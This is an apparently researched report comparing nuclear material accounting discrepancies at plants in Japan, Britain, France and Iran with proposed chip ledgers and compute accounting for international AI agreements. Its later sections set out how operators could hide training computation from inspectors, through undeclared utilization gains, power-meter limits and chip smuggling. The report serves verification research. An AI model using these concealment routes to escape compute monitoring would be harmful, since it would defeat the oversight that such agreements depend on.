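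Officials said the material had built up as dust in 17 gloveboxes on the production line, according to the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor in *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). A PNC spokesman said the company had not expected so much to stick there. The IAEA appears to have said that it already knew about the plutonium and had it under safeguards. The source for this is a hostile North Korean letter, circulated by the IAEA, that accused the agency of excusing Japan while pursuing North Korea over a much smaller amount.

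The government had good evidence that most of the plutonium was in the boxes, but the inspectors needed to know whether all of it was there, to within a few kilograms. After the disclosure, PNC shut the plant and spent about $100 million to clean out or replace the old boxes and install better equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF had fallen below 10 kg.

The clean-out is strong evidence that at least 59 of the 69 kg had never left the plant. It also confirmed that the operator had identified the main cause correctly. But the remaining MUF could still have been larger than a significant quantity, and more than eight years had passed since the operator first noticed the problem, compared with the IAEA's goal of one month for this kind of material.

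A related problem at the same site involved scrap from decades of fuel research. Press reports in the mid-1990s put the plutonium in it at 100 to 150 kg. Much of the scrap was impure, and moisture and light elements produced extra neutrons that disturbed the measurements. The uncertainty for badly contaminated scrap was 10 to 50%, compared with the 4% the IAEA expected for a scrap store. With 150 kg and an uncertainty of 10%, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be 49 kg.

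The IAEA wanted chemical analysis here too, but PNC would first have to purify the scrap. The two sides agreed on a five-year programme in 1998. When Lyman looked for the outcome in 2005, he found no public information beyond a brief mention of seals and surveillance for scrap storage.

### The 206 kg at Tokai

The Tokai reprocessing plant had separated 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the estimated amount in the fuel it had processed. Japan announced the difference in January 2003. *Plutonium 'missing' at Japanese N-plant* (2003), in the newspaper Dawn, reports that an official blamed it mostly on poor measurements and miscalculation. It also reports that the ministry presumed 94 kg had gone unmeasured into waste water, and denied that anyone could have illegally removed plutonium.

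A few months later, the government gave a fuller breakdown:

| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 |
| Left in the metal cladding of the fuel | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

The 206 kg was a shipper-receiver difference, not the MUF from a single balance. The starting figure came from calculations of how much plutonium reactors had made, and those calculations have their own errors. Plutonium-241 also has a half-life of about 14 years, so fuel loses some of its plutonium in storage before it reaches the plant. A correct account should subtract this decay and the plutonium in waste. Much of the original difference therefore arose because the figures compared were not calculated on the same basis.

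Lyman doubted the corrections because it was unclear how anyone could know them so precisely. Plutonium in cladding and liquid waste is hard to measure, and the isotopic composition of the original fuel was also uncertain. The estimate for waste rose from 94 to 106 kg within a few months, which somewhat supports his doubts, although the first figure was presented as a presumption.

The IAEA accepted that past measurements of waste had been inadequate. *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003), published by UN News, reports that the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, remained confident that nobody had diverted material from the plant. In 1996, at least six years before the public announcement, the agency had agreed with Japan to take random samples from the waste tanks. UN News reports that the agency expected the corrected amounts to match its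 own data. Independent samples support the waste explanation better than the operator's calculations alone would.

The remaining 59 kg is 0.8% of the roughly 7,100 kg estimated to have been in the fuel. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% for a reprocessing balance, but independent errors would partly cancel over many years. If the plant processed 284 kg in each of 25 years, with an independent 1% error each year, the uncertainty of the total would be only 14 kg, less than a quarter of the difference. The difference is unremarkable only if much of the error persisted from year to year, or if the reactor calculations were less accurate than the plant's measurements.

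### The leak at THORP

BNFL ran the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in northwest England. In 2004 a pipe that fed one of the plant's two input accountancy tanks began to leak. By the time staff identified the leak in April 2005, 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had collected inside the plant, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. On average, a significant quantity of plutonium had escaped from the pipe about every 12 days.

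Safeguards staff were the first to notice a problem. In March 2005, about eight months after the leak began, they found an anomalous shipper-receiver difference, and the company confirmed the cause a month later. The instruments that should have detected the leak gave no warning, and several were faulty. Accounting revealed the loss, but far too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

The 190 kg loss was 28 times the σMUF of 6.7 kg that THORP's designers expected for an annual balance, so its size cannot explain the delay. The location of the break is a likelier reason. The pipe broke upstream of the accountancy tank, where staff make the first good measurement of plutonium. The measured input would not have included the escaped solution, so a balance that started at the tank could look normal while the leak continued. The loss would have appeared only when someone compared the tank measurements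 with the amounts the reactor operators had declared for the fuel.

This may also explain an apparent contradiction that both Lyman and Kuperman and colleagues criticise. In 2001, BNFL and Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for THORP, said that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there. After the leak, BNFL said that its accounting system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material closer to real time. Both statements could be true if the frequent balances covered only the process after the tank. Even so, the plant had no prompt check on the first part of the process, and Euratom had not noticed the loss although it had access to the operator's accounts. BNFL's inquiry recommended a tracking system that would quickly detect material leaking or going to the wrong place.

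The case supports a narrower conclusion than that of Kuperman and colleagues, who conclude that even advanced safeguards cannot come close to the IAEA's detection goals. The plant's routine for comparing figures and acting on them failed, and better instruments would not have fixed that. None of the plutonium left the plant through the leak, and a diverter would have found it hard to carry away 83 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid. A slow theft of purified plutonium would have been much smaller and harder to see in the accounts.

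An audit published in February 2005, before the safeguards staff found the anomaly, showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg at Sellafield. This figure is separate from the leak, though the two often appear together. Lyman's 2005 paper gives it as the figure for Sellafield, while Kuperman and colleagues assign it to the site's mixed-oxide fuel plant. BNFL said the MUF did not mean anyone had removed material, and that its accounting methods followed international best practice. Without σMUF and a clear boundary for the balance, the figure does not show whether the plant had an unusual problem.

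### The clean-out at Cadarache

The mixed-oxide fuel plant at Cadarache in southern France had two accounting problems. In 2002 Euratom reported an unacceptable MUF after its annual inventory check. The plant's operator, Cogema, and the inspectors later attributed it to differences between their measurement methods and to old materials that were poorly described in the records. Euratom accepted Cogema's explanation in 2004. Lyman asks why the old materials had not caused trouble before 2002, but his paper contains no public answer.

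The plant closed in 2004. Its former operator, by then called Areva, expected workers to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. By October 2009, the French Atomic Energy Commission had collected 22 kg and thought the total might reach 39 kg. The nuclear safety authority ordered the work to stop.

Kuperman and colleagues describe this as an underestimate of almost five significant quantities, but that figure corresponds to the expected total of 39 kg. The underestimate itself would be 31 kg, or just under four significant quantities. The operator had still missed about four-fifths of the plutonium in its equipment.

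Workers discovered this plant's holdup only when they dismantled the plant, whereas staff at the Japanese fuel plant looked for holdup because of the MUF. As the powder settled in the boxes, the accounts should have shown an apparent loss, unless another error hid it or the operator had already explained it in some other way. The 2002 discrepancy may have been part of the same problem, but the available sources do not connect the two. If it was, the explanation Euratom accepted in 2004 missed the main cause.

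### Iran: a discrepancy and a loss of access

In August 2011 IAEA inspectors checked natural uranium metal and waste left over from conversion experiments at a laboratory in Tehran. They measured 19.8 kg less uranium than the 270.7 kg the operator had declared. Iran said the waste contained more uranium than the inspectors had measured, and in 2012 it offered to process the waste and recover the uranium. The discrepancy was about 0.2% of a significant quantity, which is 10 tonnes for natural uranium, but it interested the inspectors because the experiments had produced uranium metal, which has uses in weapons.

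The IAEA returned to the issue in its December 2015 assessment of Iran's past weapons-related work. It concluded that any nuclear material available to that work would have been within the uncertainties of accounting and measurement. This means the accounts could not distinguish a small use of undeclared material from ordinary error.

Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60% uranium-235 since Israel, and then the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of this material when Israel attacked, which is about ten significant quantities.

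This uranium is not MUF, although people may describe it as unaccounted for. Calculating MUF requires an ending physical inventory to compare with the books, and here there is none. The material could all be intact, Iran could have moved some of it, or the attacks could have buried or dispersed it. To find out, inspectors need access to the uranium and need to reconstruct what happened to it while no seals or cameras gave them reliable information. More accurate scales would not help with this. If inspectors regain access and measure what is there, any difference from the books could become MUF.

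### Lasting bias

The American plutonium balance shows how far real records can depart from a model with independent errors. If the 111.7 tonnes had passed through the accounts in equal amounts over 65 years, and each year's total had an independent error of 1%, the standard deviation over the whole period would be about 140 kg. The actual difference was 2,400 kg, or 17 times as much. Even an independent error of 5% a year would give a standard deviation of about 690 kg.

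This calculation is crude, because production varied and the same plutonium could pass through several plants. But a repeated error would easily explain the difference. If the records had overstated net additions by an average of about 2% throughout, the difference would be close to 2.4 tonnes. Errors in waste measurements, holdup estimates or reactor calculations can last as long as the method that produces them, whereas the systematic errors in the model described earlier last only until the next calibration.

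A plant with such a bias can subtract its usual MUF from each new value. This would reduce false alarms if the bias came from, for example, waste that staff consistently underestimate, but it would also hide diversion of the same amount every year. The operator therefore needs to find the cause first, by measuring the waste again or opening the equipment.

### Recovered and recalculated material

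Investigators can explain a discrepancy by recovering the material or by recalculating where it must have gone. Recovery is much better evidence, because it shows that the recovered material was not stolen. At the Japanese fuel plant, the clean-out reduced the MUF by about 59 kg of plutonium, and at Rocky Flats the closure work recovered about 300 kg.

The revised estimate for the waste buried in Idaho is weaker evidence, and so are some of the Tokai corrections. Waste is a convenient explanation because it often contains a lot of material and nobody can measure it accurately. Investigators who look for missing plutonium in waste can usually raise the estimate, and they have less reason to keep looking once the accounts nearly balance. Independent samples, like those the IAEA took from the tanks at Tokai, limit how much the estimate can change.

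Recovery can take a long time because staff may have to stop the plant, work through radioactive equipment and analyse what they find. Some of the delays in these cases were not technical. PNC agreed to cut open its boxes only after the dispute became public, and at THORP nobody spotted the growing difference for eight months. The statistical tests described earlier measure how soon the data could trigger an alarm, not how long people take to agree that it needs an explanation.

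### Diversions that leave no case report

The absence of theft among the investigated cases is weak evidence that theft is rare. Investigators tend to examine large discrepancies, and the largest usually come from holdup, waste or leaks, since a diverter has reason to take too little to be noticed. A successful diverter who stayed within the measurement error would not prompt an investigation.

As calculated earlier, if someone took 8 kg from a full-size Rokkasho, the annual balance would have only a 6% chance of raising an alarm. About 94% of such diversions would therefore lead to no investigation of the balance. Seals, cameras and other checks might reveal some of them, but the accounting record would not show how many went undetected.

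The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample of innocent discrepancies. A campaign group publicised one in Japan, and the one at Cadarache became known because the plant closed. Plants still operating may have similar amounts of holdup that nobody has yet had reason to recover. Many of the known discrepancies come from the United States and Japan because they publish unusually detailed figures, while a country that publishes nothing can appear to have none.

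A complete clean-out can provide better evidence about a particular plant. If workers recover an amount close to the cumulative MUF and measure it accurately, a large theft is unlikely. If they recover much less, the discrepancy remains unexplained. A small diversion could still go undetected if the old waste records or the original production figures are uncertain by more than 8 kg, as they are for much of the American plutonium.

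## Counting AI chips: a ledger of items

Some researchers have proposed that governments agree to limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Inspectors can't weigh a finished computation as they can nuclear material, but large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make them. The proposals therefore start with an inventory in which each state would declare its AI chips and the data centres that hold them, and inspectors would check the totals.

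*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor what the chips do. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal computing power, in one place. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

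The inspections could begin without new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors already do much the same with fuel assemblies at reactors.

### The balance in chips

The chip ledger has the same form as a nuclear material balance:

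difference = (opening count + made or imported − exported or destroyed) − closing count

An invented state might report these figures for one year.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening count | 700,000 |
| Made or imported | 350,000 |
| Exported | 30,000 |
| Destroyed | 20,000 |
| Book count at year's end | 1,000,000 |
| Closing count | 999,000 |
| Difference | +1,000 |

At a large plutonium plant, a shortfall of 0.1% would usually be well within measurement error. A count of AI chips has no measurement error, because each chip, like a fuel assembly, is a whole object with its own number. Inspectors therefore need no σMUF or alarm threshold, and they have to trace any difference, however small.

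Identifiers also let inspectors compare two lists instead of two totals. Suppose the books list 1,300 chips that nobody can find, while the data centres hold 300 chips that are not in the books. The totals differ by only 1,000 because the surplus offsets part of the shortage, much as the apparent gain at Savannah River reduced the American uranium total. With the lists, inspectors can investigate each discrepancy. They might learn that staff scrapped 900 of the missing chips without paperwork and sent 250 away for repair, which leaves 150 to explain. Inspectors cannot trace a missing kilogram of plutonium this way because it has no identifier.

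Inspectors can check a list of a million chips by examining a random sample. By the sampling formula given earlier, if 1,000 of the listed chips are missing, a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 are missing, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 to have the same chance.

However, someone can copy a label or replace a working circuit board with a dead one. A stronger check would have the chip identify itself with a secret key stored inside it, but this works only if nobody can extract the key.

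### Where the uncertainty enters

A ledger can balance and still be incomplete. If the invented state hides 5,000 chips before its first declaration, the opening and closing counts are both 5,000 too low, so the difference between them does not change. Undeclared uranium is missing from nuclear accounts in the same way.

Chips can also disappear after they leave the factory but before they are registered. They often pass through a server manufacturer and one or more dealers before they reach a data centre. If chips are registered only at the data centre, one that a dealer diverts is never recorded. Registering chips at the factory lets inspectors see that nobody received the shipment and identify the missing chip by its number.

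Diverted chips can also be hidden among failed ones. The 20,000 destroyed chips in the table are 2% of the stock, an invented but plausible figure. If staff took 1,000 working chips and recorded them as scrap, the difference would be zero. Waste at a plutonium plant can hide diversion in the same way, but scrap chips are easier to control because inspectors can require operators to keep them until someone has matched their serial numbers and watched their destruction.

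The remaining uncertainty comes from adding up different chip models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, explains in *AI Chip Sales* that it converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, while Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for sale to China, counts as about 0.15.

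How much an H20 counts for depends heavily on the choice of unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100-equivalents. It adds that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference (running a trained model) because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. Under an agreement about inference, the same chips might therefore count for nearly seven times as much. The unit also affects measured growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

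Negotiators could settle this by agreeing on a conversion table. A poor conversion factor may make the limit too strict or too loose, but it does not hide any chips if the ledger lists them by model and number. Negotiators would also have to decide which chips count as AI chips.

### Estimates of today's stocks

No public ledger of AI chips exists, so researchers estimate stocks from company accounts, prices, analysts' figures and press reports. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two. It is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed more than the other companies, and least confident about Amazon. It does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that recent sales far exceed older ones.

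Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributed about a quarter of the stock at the end of 2025 to Google and more than 70% to the five largest American cloud and internet companies together. Google's share implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers who uses the chips, for which figures are less certain because Google, for example, does not publish how it divides its chips between its own AI laboratory and its customers.

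| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Range or omission |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all chips | About 5 million | Its own TPU chips alone: 3.1 to 4.5 million |
| Google DeepMind, chips in use | – | About 1 to 2.5 million |
| Chinese companies | About 1 million (just over 5% of the total) | Leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad |
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

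Another method starts from customs records and adds domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, by this method, about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The 10% describes where chips went and the 5% in the table describes who owns them, so the two figures are compatible. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat a count of verified computing systems in China as a lower bound because so little information is public.

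Such estimates can also contain bookkeeping errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. The mistake inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Like the 156 kg mistake at the K-25 uranium plant, it lay outside any calculated error range.

If analysts estimated a state's stock at one million chips with an interval spanning a factor of two, the range would run from about 700,000 to 1.4 million. Analysts could then detect that a state had declared only half its chips, but they could not detect 1,000 missing chips.

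### Chips that have already gone missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have moved large numbers there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate the number smuggled at 660,000.

The first calculation starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI discounted these allegations because some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, using a central guess that 25% of smuggling has been detected, with a range of 10 to 80%. This calculation gives 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the volume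 each one handles, and gives 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two calculations produced the final estimate and a narrower interval. The narrowing is fully justified only if the calculations rest on separate evidence. Epoch AI notes that some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the published range.

The largest alleged case involves servers worth $2.5 billion from the American manufacturer Supermicro. According to Fortune (2026), the company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty to charges that he directed the scheme.

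Another case resembles a shipper-receiver difference. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 might be in China, in storage or on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI's estimated range for the number smuggled starts at zero. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If a register tracked each chip from the factory, investigators could ask Megaspeed to show them the specific 50,000 chips.

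National trade figures show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smuggling, although customs services can also disagree because they value goods or record their origin differently. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found diverted chips in procurement and trade records. It said its count was almost certainly too low because it covered only six months and included only chips named in the documents.

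This smuggling happened without a compulsory register, so it is weak evidence of how well a register would work. But it shows that sellers can lose track of chips after the first sale, and that buyers in China will pay enough to make smuggling worthwhile. Smuggling is also closer to theft than to diversion by a state, because the exporting government is trying to stop it, whereas under an international agreement the government hiding the chips might also control the customs service.

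### Checking where a chip is

After counting a chip, an inspector needs some assurance that it stays where it was. Cameras can provide this inside a data centre. Scher and Thiergart describe another method, in which several servers at known locations send signals to the chip and time its replies. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but he cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. To make the chip seem closer, he would have to extract its secret key and put it in another device near the server.

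The check cannot locate chips that do not respond. If 1% of a million chips are switched off or under repair on a given day, 10,000 will not respond, and 1,000 stolen chips are hard to distinguish from them. Most of the chips that were not stolen will eventually come back online, so a long absence is better evidence of theft than a short one.

The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) proposed that chip owners outside the United States periodically prove that their chips are not in China. It also proposed that companies notify the government of every export, re-export and change of owner. Together these measures would come close to a chip ledger for American exports.

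The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips. They could use inspections, sworn statements by companies or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not confirm it.

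A House committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Congress was still considering a location requirement (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

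Nvidia already sells some of this technology. It introduced a monitoring product called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that in late 2026 the company said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its location tracking. These measures serve American export controls. Another government would have little reason to trust location reports from an American company alone, so an international agreement would need a system that both sides could examine.

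### One chip in a thousand

The difference of 1,000 chips in the invented ledger is 0.1% of the stock. Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about half the H100's rated speed for 8-bit operations, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1.979 × 10^15. Suppose also that the chips achieve 40% of that rate on average. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the missing chips could do

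1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. On these assumptions, about 800 chips could reach that amount in a year, and about 80 could reach the 10^24 limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of what the 1,000 chips could do in a year.

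A small percentage can therefore matter here, as it does at a large plutonium plant. But the comparison with the 8 kg significant quantity is loose, because the EU's threshold triggers legal duties and does not mark the point where a model becomes dangerous. The number of chips that matters may also shrink. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, about 270 chips could do next year what takes 800 now, and about 90 could do it the year after.

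Better instruments would help at the plutonium plant, but inspectors can already count the declared chips exactly, and counting them again would not reveal 1,000 that the state never declared. They need evidence that the declaration is complete. For new chips, they can compare the factories' shipments with the data centres' receipts, chip by chip. This is feasible because so few companies make the chips, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Another reason is that developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

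Chips sold before the register began are harder to find. Scher and colleagues suggest using sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and monitoring of electricity use. Electricity monitoring would be of little use for finding a small cache. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 1,000 H100s would need about 1.4 megawatts, an amount a factory could easily use.

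The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so new chips will soon dwarf the existing stock. Old chips still matter, according to Scher and colleagues, because the risk depends on how many chips are outside monitoring, whatever their share of the total. If the declared stock grew from one million to ten million, the hidden 1,000 would fall from 0.1% to 0.01% of it, but they could still do 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year until they wore out.

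## Adding up the computation: where measurement error returns

Even if inspectors count a state's AI chips exactly, the state could use some of them for a training run that an agreement forbids. If the agreement limits computation, inspectors have to estimate how much computation the declared chips performed and how much of it the declared uses account for. These estimates have measurement error, and in a large data centre an error of 5% is enough to hide several training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

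### A balance of computation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this method compute accounting. Inspectors first verify how much AI computation took place in the known data centres, then verify that declared uses account for a high fraction of it. If little is left over, nobody can have used those data centres for a large undeclared project.

The term is older than this use of it. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), compute accounting means estimating how much computation a cloud company's customer has consumed, from data the company already keeps for billing. Such an estimate is useful even if nobody knows what the customer was doing, because no single job can be larger than the customer's total. Baker and colleagues add the comparison with declared uses, which turns the estimate into a balance:

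unexplained computation = estimated total − computation explained by declared uses

The basic formula for the total is

total = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can perform. Utilization is the share of that speed it achieves on average, which is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform the following in a year at 40% utilization:

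100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

Its balance for the year might look like this:

| Entry | Computation (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Estimated total | 126 |
| Declared: training | 70 |
| Declared: running models for users | 40 |
| Declared: experiments and tests | 12 |
| Unexplained | 4 |

The last line of the table corresponds to a plutonium plant's MUF. If the declared figures are exact and the estimated total has a systematic error of 5%, the standard deviation of the unexplained amount is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The table's 4 × 10^25 FLOP is well within that error, even though it is four times the EU's threshold. By the 3.3σ rule, the smallest hidden use that inspectors could reliably detect is about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which 16,000 of the chips would perform in a year.

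A hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP would have a 7% chance of causing an alarm, compared with 5% if nothing were hidden. To detect it reliably, inspectors would need to know the total to within 0.24%.

The 5% error is an assumption and may be too low. Inspectors can determine the number of chips and the time quite closely, but utilization is harder to estimate because it can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. If the true value is 40%, a 5% error means knowing it to within two percentage points. Peak speed also depends on the number format, since an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

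The error is also mostly systematic, because inspectors would probably apply one assumption about utilization to thousands of chips doing the same job, and a mistake in that assumption would affect all of them. If each chip's estimate instead had its own independent error of 5%, the errors of 100,000 chips would nearly cancel, leaving an error of 0.016% in the total.

### Operations needed and operations performed

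Inspectors also have to decide which operations to count. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model processes some data, and a backward pass, which uses intermediate results from the forward pass to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. Storing all these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Inspectors can count model operations, which are the operations required for training, each counted once, or hardware operations, which also include the repeats.

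The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common approximation for the model operations in training a large language model:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. By this formula, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The forward pass uses about two of the six operations per parameter per token, and the backward pass uses the other four. A developer who repeats the whole forward pass therefore performs eight operations instead of the six needed, which is a third more.

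The difference can determine whether a training run crosses a limit. A run that needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the EU's threshold, but if the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. The European Commission tells developers they need not count such repeats. A power meter's reading includes them, because the chips use energy for every operation.

### Three ways to compare chips with declared work

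Baker and colleagues describe three ways to account for compute using sensors outside the chips. In all three, inspectors need another method to confirm that the declared work took place, such as repeating parts of it.

The simplest option uses chip-hours, the number of active chips multiplied by the hours they run. Inspectors can count these with an electricity meter on the power supply of each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. The data centre in the example has 876 million chip-hours a year. The declared work explains

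chip-hours = declared model operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

To add up the computation, inspectors have to assume a utilization. If they assume 40% and the operator has improved its software to reach 44% without telling them, the declared work takes less time than they think. The operator then has 80 million chip-hours to spare, enough for about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the balance shows no discrepancy.

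Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to assume a high utilization, close to the best anyone could achieve. That assumption can instead cause false alarms. If inspectors assume 44% and an honest operator reaches only 40%, 80 million chip-hours appear unexplained. Inspectors could reduce these false alarms by helping the operator run its chips more efficiently, but some variation would remain. Meta, for example, found that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

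The second option is to estimate hardware operations from the chips' power draw. Inspectors then multiply the declared model operations by an allowance for repeats. Allowing no repeats is the cautious choice, but it would leave a quarter of the computation unexplained at an honest developer who repeats every forward pass. If inspectors allow for full repetition, a developer who repeats nothing can hide undeclared computation within the allowance. An agreement could limit how much developers may repeat, though a complete ban would make training much less efficient. The problem hardly arises when a finished model answers users, because answering requires no backward pass and normally involves no repeats.

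In the third option, inspectors record how power draw or data traffic changes over time, and accept chip-hours as explained only if the pattern fits the declared job. They can learn what pattern to expect by running the job on similar chips that they control. This complements the chip-hour count because software that raises utilization may also change the pattern. The check would fail if an operator could produce the expected pattern in fewer chip-hours, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to find out how feasible that is.

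All three options also need separate checks for declared work that is not AI, such as scientific simulations run on data-centre chips. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other kinds of chip where possible.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so the electricity a chip consumes limits how many operations it could have performed. Inspectors can estimate that number by multiplying the energy by the operations performed per joule. A more accurate meter improves only the energy figure. If the meter is accurate to 0.5% and the operations-per-joule figure to 5%, the combined error is 5.02%, and a perfect meter would reduce it only to 5%.

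In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much computation an operator could hide from a power meter. They ran one type of calculation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly because of the number format, but it still varied by a factor of two within one format. The idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on its state.

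From these ranges they calculated how much hidden computation inspectors could not rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at peak speed in the declared number format.

| What the inspectors know | Hidden computation they cannot rule out (share of capacity) |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | A limit between 0.41 and 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it under the same conditions | Up to 0.34 |
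| Also that any hidden work is of a type already measured | Up to 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout | Up to 0.059 |

The 0.41 comes from a demonstration in which a run with hidden work used the same energy as one without it. The 1.16 is calculated by setting every unknown to its worst value at once, a combination that may be impossible in practice. It can exceed 1 because the chip is faster in some number formats than in the declared format.

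Each later row depends on assumptions that may not hold. The second row requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed during the declared work, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for observing it is ready for use. If inspectors don't know the clock speed, the limit stays at about one. The last two rows also require inspectors to know what kind of work a cheater would hide.

These shares are limits, not standard deviations, so the 3.3σ rule does not apply to them. The data centre in the example could perform 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year at peak speed. If the shares held there, a power meter combined with a check of the number format would miss at least 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, as much as all the declared work. With every restriction in place, up to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP could still go unnoticed, which is 19 times the EU's threshold.

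Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips, and the results for a whole data centre could be better or worse. They left open how to calculate the limit when an operator can also choose how to divide the work among many chips. Different chips of the same model agreed to within 2 to 3%, which suggests that inspectors could use measurements from one chip for others like it, but nobody has measured how well this works across different models and cooling systems. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from a counter inside the chip, whereas inspectors would need a separate meter. If they put it on the supply to the whole building, the reading would include the energy used by cooling and other equipment. To measure each chip separately, they might have to modify thousands of servers.

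### The European Commission's 30% margin

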